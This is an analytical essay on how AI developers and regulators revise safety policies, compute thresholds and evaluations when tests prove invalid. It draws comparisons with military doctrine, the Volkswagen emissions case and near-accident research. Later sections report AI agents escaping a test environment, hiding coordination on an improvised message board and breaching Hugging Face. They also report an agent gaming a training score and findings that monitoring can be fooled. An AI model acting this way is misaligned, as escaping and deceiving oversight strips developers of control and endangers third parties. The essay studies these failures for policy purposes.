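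A fixed rule for combining the tests gives very different results. The table assumes that each test also wrongly flags 10% of safe models.

| Rule for clearing a model | Dangerous model wrongly cleared | Safe model wrongly held back |
|---|---|---|
| Pass one test chosen in advance | 10% | 10% |
| Pass any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Pass at least three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Pass all five | 0.001% | 41% |

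Extra tests help if the developer commits to a majority rule before it sees any results. Five tests are then wrong about one-twelfth as often as one. If the developer instead picks a favourable result afterwards, the five tests miss a dangerous model about four times as often as a single test would. In the earlier example, where the developer thought its model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, passing one test of this quality reduced that chance to 1.2%. A pass found by trying up to five tests reduces it only to about 4.4%.

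Real tests are rarely independent. If all five fail for the same reason, such as poor elicitation, choosing among them adds less risk, but their agreement is also weaker evidence. A company has the same freedom whenever it can make a choice after seeing a result, including how to word a threshold.

The 41% figure does not apply if a test is broken and the developer would have thrown it out whatever its result. Outsiders have to judge whether both conditions hold.

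### Five things to check

Neither side has proposed a full set of criteria, but the arguments above suggest five. None proves that a revision is honest, and a company could fail one for an innocent reason.

The timing of a change helps show whether it was justified. If the company rewrote the rule before anyone knew the result, the result can't have been the motive. Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants a much stronger justification when a decision is pending, and he thinks companies should sometimes keep to a rule they have come to think foolish, even when this does them real harm. A late change can still be made in good faith, because developers often discover that a test is broken only by running it.

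One sign that a revision is justified is that someone showed the evaluation's fault independently. The best evidence comes from another method or from people with no stake in the answer. The Butt Report, for example, used photographs to check bomber crews' claims. A company's own account of a flaw can be correct, but outsiders have less reason to trust it.

**One sign is whether the company still reports the result under the old standard.** For a few models after the change, it can report the conclusions under both the old rule and the new one. This takes little extra work if the old assessment is still possible, and the company can still act on the new rule. Readers can then see which models passed only because of the change.

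One sign of a justified revision is that the company changed the part of the framework that failed. An invalid test is grounds for replacing the test, but raising a threshold or weakening safeguards requires separate evidence.

**Revisions that mostly loosen a policy are grounds for suspicion.** Honest corrections to an uncertain first draft should tighten some rules and loosen others. Of the eight main changes to Anthropic's policy listed in the previous section, six made stricter measures less likely to apply. The list leaves out some additions, such as a new threshold for AI research in 2024 and a new category for sabotage by AI systems in 2026, and some removals. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, along with its references to cyber operations, and that Anthropic did not explain why in the new policy. However, a company that had deliberately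 started with a very cautious policy would also mostly loosen it.

### Three of Anthropic's changes

| | Tests fixed in advance give way to an argued case, October 2024 | Lower AI-research threshold removed, February 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold reworded, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After a year of use; no model had crossed a threshold | Two weeks after Anthropic said it could barely rule the threshold out | After one strong model had passed, shortly before the release of stronger ones |
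| Independent evidence of a fault | Little, though Anthropic documented the problems | METR faulted the test, but thought the bar was too high | None cited |
| Old result still reported | Anthropic listed where it had broken the old rules | No | Partly |
| Layer at fault and layer changed | Test and test | Test and threshold | Threshold and threshold |
| Direction | Mixed | Looser | Mostly looser |

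The October 2024 change does best. Anthropic changed the layer that had failed and published its own lapses, although dropping rules it had broken was convenient for the company. The revision was probably justified, but it made later unjustified ones harder to spot. A developer that has to argue that its model is safe, without naming its tests beforehand, can choose the tests that support its argument, and the five-test calculation shows why that is a problem.

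Anthropic's removal of the lower of its two AI-research thresholds in February 2026 drew much less attention than the end of the pause promise, though it looks worse on these criteria. On 10 February, Anthropic was still explaining why it was hard to rule out that a model had reached this threshold, which was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. By 24 February, it had removed the threshold. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 had a single threshold, set where the higher of the two had been, and that Anthropic no longer promised the formal argument about misaligned models that the lower one had required.

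The flaw was in the test, which relied heavily on the staff survey that METR later criticised. METR also complained that the threshold was too high to serve as a warning, which was a reason to lower it. By Mowshowitz's reading of the August risk report, substantial numbers of engineers thought by then that AI could replace junior employees within several months. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to decide whether its models had reached that point.

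Two points favour Anthropic. Thomas says that drafts much like the final policy had circulated among staff for at least three months, so Anthropic did not improvise the rewrite after testing Claude Opus 4.6. Its sabotage reports already covered much of what the lower threshold would have required, so the practical loss was small. The revision is still the closest of the three to moving the goalposts, because Anthropic removed a threshold when it could no longer show that its models were below it.

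### "Significantly help" and "functionally substitute"

The May 2026 change is harder to judge. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the first model it released under the new wording, Anthropic set the two versions side by side and called the change a clarification. The company believed its earlier arguments for clearing models would work equally well under either version. Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the policy itself describes the change as a revision and that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross.

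He is right that the new wording requires the model to do more. But "strictly" is too strong, because Anthropic also lowered the amount of harm that counts. The old threshold covered weapons that could do damage "far beyond" COVID-19's, while the new one covers damage comparable to the pandemic or worse. A model that could replace a specialist in designing a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. Such a model is probably rarer than one that helps a great deal without replacing anyone, so the change as a whole makes the threshold harder to reach.

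The timing fits both a justified revision and moving the goalposts. Anthropic had already judged Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at that point, to be below the old threshold, so it did not need the revision to clear that model. But it released stronger models within weeks, and outsiders do not know what it had learned about them by 26 May.

The testing of Opus 4.8 does not help much either. Anthropic ran only automated tests for biological weapons, without expert reviewers or trials with human participants, because the model was generally weaker than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scored lower on most of the measures but higher on two. Testing a weaker model less is a reasonable way to save effort when the threshold stays the same. But Anthropic was applying a new standard for the first time, and it cleared Opus 4.8 largely by comparing it with a model it had cleared under the old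 one.

Mowshowitz asked Anthropic to say openly if a model ever crossed the old threshold but not the new one, though he did not think Opus 4.8 had. Anthropic partly did so in August, when it reported that its models might give significant help to the relevant groups without meeting the new definition. This candour was useful, but it also suggests that the two wordings can give different results, which is hard to reconcile with calling the change a clarification.

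Whether the new threshold is better depends on what makes biological weapons hard to make. Anthropic thinks the main barrier is a shortage of leading experts. Mowshowitz thinks many barriers add up, and that a well-funded state might succeed with a group of second-rate virologists. If he is right, a model could make an attack much more likely by removing several lesser obstacles, without replacing a leading expert. The five criteria cannot show who is right. That would take evidence about past weapons programmes and where skilled teams get stuck.

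The criteria also don't settle whether Anthropic was justified in dropping its promise to pause, which is the largest question about that promise. Unreliable tests were a poor reason to drop it, but Anthropic's argument about competitors is relevant to whether the commitment should stand. Weighing that argument requires estimating what competitors would do during a pause and deciding how much a broken promise matters in itself.

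In April, Mowshowitz wrote that he would say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. He did not specify how long or how costly the pause would have to be, so it is unclear whether the measures Anthropic announced in November qualify.

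## How can laws and regulatory thresholds change when their measures fail?

Anthropic can rewrite its voluntary policy once its board agrees. Changing a measure in law usually takes longer, because legislators or officials have to act and opponents can challenge the change in court. The laws on frontier AI determine which models they cover by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. They rely largely on tests chosen by developers to find out whether a covered model is dangerous.

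### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 2026, presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set their thresholds ten times as high, at 10²⁶.

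A developer can work out a model's training compute before training begins, from the number of chips and how long they will run. Measuring compute doesn't require agreement on what counts as a dangerous ability, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Regulators can therefore use compute to decide easily which models to examine, though it is a poor indicator of whether a particular model is dangerous.

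Thresholds based on training compute can miss capable models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed early on. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that matched OpenAI's o1, then among the best available, on several tests of mathematics and coding.

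Training methods also keep improving. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, 28 months ago, which is enough time for three and a half halvings. If the estimate still holds, a developer can now match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations at that time using about an eleventh of the compute. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a model reason for longer when answering. New York's definition counts later fine-tuning as part of training, but not the compute a model uses to answer questions.

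At the same time, far more developers can afford a large training run. The experts who led drafting of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that its safety chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years.

These trends call for opposite corrections. A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger should fall, because reaching that level takes less compute over time, while a threshold meant to catch the leading models should rise. The EU and California have both written the second aim into law. Article 51 requires the Commission to make its thresholds "reflect the state of the art", and California intends its definition to cover models at the frontier.

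That keeps smaller companies free of duties designed for the largest. But a model that can guide a novice through making a virus doesn't become safer when a better model comes out. A legislature could therefore update its threshold as the law intends and still end supervision of a dangerous model.

### Who can change the number

In the EU, the Commission can change the compute line through a delegated act, a piece of secondary law that it writes under powers granted by the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure:

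1. The Commission consults experts named by each member state.
2. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit.
3. Either body can object within three months, and either can extend this period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the change takes effect. It can do so sooner if both say early that they have no objection.

The veto stage therefore adds at most six months to the Commission's drafting time. Article 51 obliges the Commission to update the thresholds "when necessary", but lets the Commission decide when that is. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026, after lawmakers had amended other parts of the Act. The Commission says in guidance on its website that it could adjust the figure or add other kinds of thresholds.

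The Commission can also override the threshold for individual models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a company whose model exceeds 10²⁵ can use evidence about the model's capabilities to argue that it does not pose a systemic risk. Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, lets the Commission reject a poorly supported argument. It also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, so an efficient model like R1 could still be covered.

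This makes the European threshold much less brittle than a number alone. But the evidence for an exception comes largely from capability tests, and a saturated test can't show that a model is weak. The Commission also needs staff to assess that evidence. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's drafters had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit.

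California has no equivalent of the delegated act. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer (California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). An earlier version of the bill let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. Legislators replaced this power with the annual recommendations, according to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly.

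Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, is only partly right to describe the statute as designed to evolve, because the department gives advice and the legislature must pass a new law to change anything. Legislators had a good reason to keep that decision, since the definition determines which companies face penalties, but they can leave a recommendation unread for years.

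New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that will recommend updates to the law every year from 2028. The office can write rules to implement the Act and consider requiring developers to report more information. The statute itself sets the 10²⁶ threshold, and the power to implement a law does not normally include rewriting its definitions. New York's officials can therefore probably change what developers report much faster than they can change which developers must report.

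A US president acting alone can correct or abolish a threshold set by executive order in a day. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but not because anyone had found a better measure than compute.

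### When a developer's own test proves invalid

The EU's Code of Practice addresses this problem most directly. Companies that sign it must submit a report to the EU's AI Office explaining why the risk from each model is acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. They must update the report if developments "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations conducted". External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test.

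If a signatory discovered that its trial with novices had used a version of the model that refused half their questions, it would have to redo the full risk assessment. If it could no longer show that the risk was acceptable, it would have to add safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. It would have a "reasonable" time to finish the update, and then five business days to send it to the AI Office.

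Under the Code, developers should also allow for failures they haven't found yet. Their safety margin must account for weak elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been, so a company whose tests have misled it before should set a wider margin. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1.

One provision lets a developer skip much of the testing for a new model if it scores no higher than an older model that the developer has already judged safe. If the older model turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another comparison or test the new model fully. That is surprisingly slow, since Anthropic has released several stronger models in less time.

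Signing the Code is voluntary, so the AI Office can't tighten it for a company that refuses to sign a new version. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may issue guidance in between, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It will invite companies to sign each new version, and they can withdraw at any time. A company that withdraws still has to obey the AI Act and can expect more requests for information. The AI Office's leverage comes from the Act, under which the Commission has been able since August to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

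California's SB 53 does not mention the validity of tests. It requires a large developer to review its framework every year and to publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). No official has to approve the change, so a company could loosen a threshold the day after a model crossed it, as long as it published the change and its reasons on time. Publication does help critics by making such a revision visible.

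SB 53's ban on misleading statements may matter more. If a company knows that a test misses dangerous models and still cites a pass as evidence of safety, it is probably breaking the law. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This protects honest mistakes, but it also gives companies some reason not to look too hard for faults in their tests, since not knowing about them is legally safer. The strength of that incentive depends on how much checking courts decide is reasonable.

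New York copied most of these provisions. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a company breaks its own framework. The law doesn't penalize a weak framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise as little as possible. Earlier drafts would have required an outside audit, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that negotiators dropped that requirement.

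| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁵, with exceptions for individual models | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Who can change the line | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Legislature | Legislature |
| Scheduled official review | Code of Practice, at least every two years | Definitions, every year from January 2027 | Whole Act, every year from January 2028 |
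| Revised framework | To the AI Office within five business days, with reasons | Published within 30 days, with reasons | Published within 30 days, with reasons |
| Specific duty when a test proves invalid | Code signatories reassess the risk | None | None |

### Do regulators leave old rules in place?

American legal scholars have argued for decades about whether regulators can keep their rules up to date. US agencies make most rules by publishing a proposal, inviting comments and issuing a final version with an explanation. Thomas McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) described how this process had become slower and slower. From the 1970s, courts examined the explanations more closely, while presidents and Congress required economic analyses and White House review. Agencies responded by spending years on each rule, or by avoiding rules and relying on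 informal guidance.

McGarity thought this also discouraged agencies from correcting their rules. Officials who have spent five years defending a rule don't want to reopen it, even if its scientific basis has changed. The Supreme Court had made reopening harder in 1983, when it ruled that the Reagan administration could not scrap a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without a reasoned explanation. The ruling protects the public from reversals made for convenience, but an agency with a good reason to change a rule must justify the change just as thoroughly.

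Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested McGarity's claim against data on thousands of federal rules. In *Is Federal Rulemaking "Ossified"?* (2010), they found that agencies issued a large number of rules, many of them fairly quickly. Rules subject to extra procedures were often no slower, though this was less true of proposals that had already been pending for a long time. Their 2012 study of Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990 also found little evidence of serious delay.

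Richard Pierce, another law professor, replied that most of the Interior Department's rules were minor and that ossification affects the important, contested ones. Data on completed rules also leaves out rules that an agency never attempted because it expected years of trouble. The two sides are probably describing different kinds of rule. A change to the compute threshold could be either kind, since it alters a single number but would make the law start or stop covering powerful companies.

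But in *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), a later study of three US agencies, McGarity, Wendy Wagner and two colleagues found that the agencies often revised their rules without any legal deadline, in many cases because the companies they regulated had asked them to. If this holds for AI, the greater danger may be that rules change mainly when they inconvenience the companies, and not when they have become too weak.

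The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, depend on technical standards that European standards bodies were due to deliver by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Lawmakers then passed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, that postponed the rules. The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU mainly gained time. The postponement shows that the EU can amend the Act within two years of passing it, but changing a compliance date is easier than agreeing on a better measure. The Commission has not yet even requested standards for general-purpose models.

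### Planned adaptation

Some regulators commit in advance to reconsider a rule. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen identified 32 programmes in US health, safety and environmental regulation that had made this commitment. They were looking for programmes that also made a systematic effort to gather new knowledge for the review, and found only five.

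Their survey was a first search, so it doesn't show how common planned adaptation is across government. But the gap between 32 and five suggests that legislators find it much easier to schedule a review than to fund the research that would make it useful.

American air-quality standards are one of the better examples of limits designed to be revised. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on major pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee, and the government funds research on their health effects. Even so, the agency kept its 1978 limit for lead until 2008, when it cut the limit to one-tenth of the old level after environmental groups had sued. For most of those 30 years, evidence had been growing that small amounts of lead harm children.

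By this standard, the European Code is better designed than the two American state laws, because its signatories must keep sending the AI Office detailed results, including random samples of what their models did in tests. California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, but developers send their confidential summaries of risks from internal use to a different agency, the Office of Emergency Services.

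### The car-emissions test after Volkswagen

Europe has replaced a failed car-emissions test with a better one, and the change involved a long argument over the threshold. In September 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected an official laboratory test. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment.

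The European test was a poor measure of road emissions even when companies did not cheat. It lasted 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and an average speed of about 34 kilometres an hour. From 2014, new types of diesel car could emit at most 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in this test. That year the International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that had commissioned the West Virginia work, reported that 15 modern diesel cars emitted about seven times the limit on the road.

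A 2007 regulation already required the Commission to adapt the test if the results no longer reflected real driving. In 2011 the Commission set up a group to develop a test on ordinary roads, but the rules for that test became law only in 2016, after the scandal. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass both the road test and a more demanding laboratory test.

The road test was more valid, but it came with a "conformity factor", the multiple of the legal limit that a car could emit and still pass. National governments agreed on a factor of 2.1 in October 2015, to be lowered later.

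| | Nitrogen oxides, mg per km |
|---|---|
| Legal limit, in the laboratory | 80 |
| Average on the road in the 2014 study | About 560 |
| Road limit for new types of car, September 2017 (factor 2.1) | 168 |
| Road limit for new types, January 2020 (factor 1.43) | 114 |
| Road limit for new types, September 2023 (factor 1.1) | 88 |

The Commission defended the factor by arguing that portable instruments are less accurate than a laboratory, so a car that meets the limit might fail because of measurement error, and that manufacturers needed time to redesign their engines. The risk of measurement error supports a modest margin, but much of the difference between 2.1 and the later factors comes from the time allowed for redesign, which has nothing to do with measurement.

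The European Parliament nearly rejected the package in February 2016, when 317 members voted to object and 323 voted against objecting. Members had to accept or reject the whole measure, so they could not remove the factor and keep the road test. The same will be true if the Commission changes the AI Act's compute threshold, because Parliament and the Council can object to a delegated act but cannot amend it.

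Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which were trying to keep polluting cars off their streets, took the Commission to court. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled in their favour. It held that the Commission could change the test but not the limit, which Parliament and the Council had set, and that the factor in effect changed the limit. The court left the factor in force temporarily to avoid disrupting car sales. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice dismissed the cities' case without deciding whether the factor was lawful, because the rules did not affect the cities directly enough for them to sue.

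Whether the EU had weakened its standard depends on the comparison. A car could now emit 168 milligrams on the road, more than twice the legal limit, and still pass. But that was less than a third of what the cars in the 2014 study had actually emitted, so manufacturers had to clean up their engines considerably to comply. The factor then fell in stages until it was close to one. The General Court's distinction is still useful, because without it an official with the power to repair a test could use that power to rewrite a limit that elected representatives had set.

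### Proposals for mandatory testing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has since done. His November outline for legislation covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the overall pace of development. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence has recommended similar steps on evaluators for the whole industry. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

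Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of Amodei's September proposal had become EU law a year earlier, though he did not mention this. Under the Code, signatories must have qualified outsiders test their most capable models, unless a new model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe or the company searches and finds nobody suitable. Embedded evaluators would go further, because people who work alongside a company's staff can see how the company ran a test as well as what it reported.

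Mandatory testing would be a larger change in the United States, where California only makes developers describe how they use outside assessors and New York dropped its audit requirement. Congress would also have to decide whether to name the tests in the statute or let an agency choose them. If the statute named them, Congress would have to pass another law each time one saturated. An agency could replace a bad test much faster, but companies would have a strong reason to lobby for an easier one.

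## How far do the military findings apply to AI developers and regulators?

The comparison between armies and AI developers holds much better for some causes of failed doctrine than for others. An AI developer is more like an army in peacetime than an army at war, because its tests stand in for an event that has not happened. Research on peacetime doctrine, such as Posen's and Kuo's, should therefore apply better to AI developers than Gartner's and Hunzeker's work on how armies learn during a war.

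### Published work on the comparison

Little published research applies the study of military innovation to AI developers. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026) cites Kuo on harmful innovation, but it is about how the alliance approaches new technology. AI researchers have borrowed more from the study of industrial accidents. Dietterich's *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) argues that people and AI systems doing dangerous work together must be as reliable as the crew of an aircraft carrier.

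The closest match is *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026). The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalization of deviance" to describe how people come to accept a breach of safety norms because nothing goes wrong. She studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. In January 1986 the seals failed and seven astronauts died.

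Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms in the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, information that never reaches the people in charge, and weakening independent oversight. They argue that all four are present at AI companies. Their list overlaps with the military causes, although they cite none of the main scholars of military doctrine. But all three of their cases ended in disaster, so the comparison can't show how often organisations with the same traits avoid disaster. They concede that the evidence from AI companies also fits organisations that are learning under difficult conditions.

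### A misleading measure

AI developers have relied on bad measures, as the saturated tests and Anthropic's survey of 16 employees showed. Another example comes from OpenAI's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that had to recreate a program during training. The agent instead exploited a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original program and received a high score. Anyone who saw only the score would have thought the model was getting better at programming.

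Gartner's model, however, predicts that organisations will keep their indicators even when they change strategy. AI evaluators have been quick to abandon theirs. METR warned that its time horizons were unreliable above 16 hours. To judge the risk from misaligned models, it now considers periodic assessments of a whole company "much more promising" than testing each model at release (*Progress Report*, 2026).

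The British Admiralty didn't know that its count of ships was wrong, and another ministry already held better records. AI developers often know that a test has failed but have nothing better to use. A misleading measure can do as much harm in AI as it did at sea, but its continued use is due less to ignorance and stubbornness.

### An interest in the existing approach

Military officers defended the methods on which they had built their careers, but AI company staff show little sign of being so attached to a particular test or policy. Karnofsky, for example, helped develop the first frameworks and later pushed Anthropic to rewrite its own. Self-interest also led the US Navy's torpedo bureau to defend its product as it was. AI developers mainly want to release models, and a strict framework can get in the way, so self-interest gives them a reason to revise their rules.

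The people who most want a release may also have the final say. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The institute also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

Developers sometimes act against their immediate commercial interest. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused part of the training of models it intended to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. But the breach had embarrassed OpenAI publicly, and the company also needed to reassure customers and governments, so the pause is weak evidence of how it would treat a problem that nobody outside knew about.

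Regulators are more like the officers. The officials McGarity describes had spent years defending a rule and had a personal stake in keeping it, and they gained nothing from a company's next launch.

### A tester who answers to the maker

The torpedo bureau judged its own weapon, and AI developers similarly run most of the tests their frameworks require. Barkett and colleagues compare this with the 737 MAX, for which Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis while acting as representatives of the US aviation regulator. When the regulator's engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them.

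Outside reviewers don't fully solve this problem if the company sets their terms. OpenAI let three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research working with METR, investigate the Hugging Face incident over six days. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes the limits of their investigation. The researchers had more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message-board entries to read. To analyse them, they relied heavily on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. OpenAI restricted them to events between 26 June and 13 July, though the activity had started weeks earlier, and gave them no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents.

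The researchers still had more freedom than this suggests. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to their conclusions, apart from those they point out.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is stronger evidence against the parallel. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start operating on a small scale without anyone's knowledge, but could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation. One METR researcher, working inside Anthropic and acting as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the company's monitoring with modest effort. In the navy, by contrast, Admiral Lockwood had to run his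 own test with a fishing net, without the bureau's approval, to get comparable evidence.

The military findings apply well to tests that developers run themselves and less well to outside reviews. But a developer can still decline to invite a reviewer, and it is most likely to do so when it expects an unfavorable review.

### Warnings that do not reach the rule-makers

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Its account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give this sequence:

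| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what this meant |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents using the board to move through the network | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | Security staff blocked a known route, rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing |
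| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and rebuilt the board | It did not yet see the wider danger |
| 11 July | Agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers | It connected them with the breach on 20 July |

This resembles the Newport torpedo tests of October 1941, whose results never reached the submarine commands that needed them.

However, the navy took 20 months of war to establish all three of the torpedo's faults, while OpenAI published a detailed account within seven weeks of the breach. OpenAI also now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

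The warnings also concerned agents escaping a test environment, and nobody has shown that news of an invalid capability test gets lost in the same way. At least some of that news got through at Anthropic, which changed its testing interval in 2024 because staff were putting the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

The military findings may apply more closely to government than to developers. In California, one agency receives developers' confidential risk summaries, and another recommends changes to the law's definitions.

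### Do organisations learn from near-accidents?

The Hugging Face breach did limited damage. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. AI developers have had a number of incidents like this but no catastrophe on the scale their frameworks are meant to prevent, so research on near-accidents is a better guide to the feedback they get than research on defeated armies.

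Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) used formerly classified records to test two theories against near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another. High-reliability researchers, who studied aircraft carriers, power grids and nuclear plants, thought good organisation could prevent them. According to a review by Purcell (2004), Sagan examined the Cuban missile crisis, the air-defence warning system and a bomber accident at Thule in Greenland, and used a nuclear alert in 1973 to judge how much the military had learned.

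Sagan concluded that the military had learned poorly from its near-accidents. The cause of a near-accident is often unclear, so people can choose the explanation that suits them. Anyone who reports a near-accident may get the blame, and senior officials have reasons to present the event as proof that the safeguards work. Secrecy also keeps one unit from learning about another's mistakes.

For example, on 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air-defence command falsely showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Six minutes later, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a technician had put a training tape into the live system, and new procedures then ensured that this could not happen again. But in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false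 warnings. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* records that the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them under control.

The military had repaired one fault without preventing the next, which supports Sagan, but people caught each false alarm in time, which supports the high-reliability view. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue that Sagan's evidence in general fits both views, since a near-disaster may show good luck or strong defences.

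Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), fairly describes high-reliability researchers' belief that well-designed organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties". The researchers don't assume that people are unusually careful or rational. They found that successful organisations put safety first, have backups for important equipment and decisions, let people close to a danger act on it, and study their near-misses.

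OpenAI's response gives some support to each side. In early July, its staff blocked the escape route they knew about, and the agents found another within days. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidance from a European safety association, lists analyses that stop at direct causes as a symptom of failure to learn. By late August, OpenAI had gone further by requiring automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a sufficiently capable model with access to tools. This monitoring could catch an escape by a new route.

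OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had already used what it learned from this incident to make its monitors better at detecting such behaviour.

Sagan's point about blame also applies. Days before OpenAI published its report, Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Legal risk gives a company reason to be careful, but also reason to write less down. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that aviation handles this better by separating airlines, regulators and accident investigators. Fear of blame did not keep every company quiet, however. In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests.

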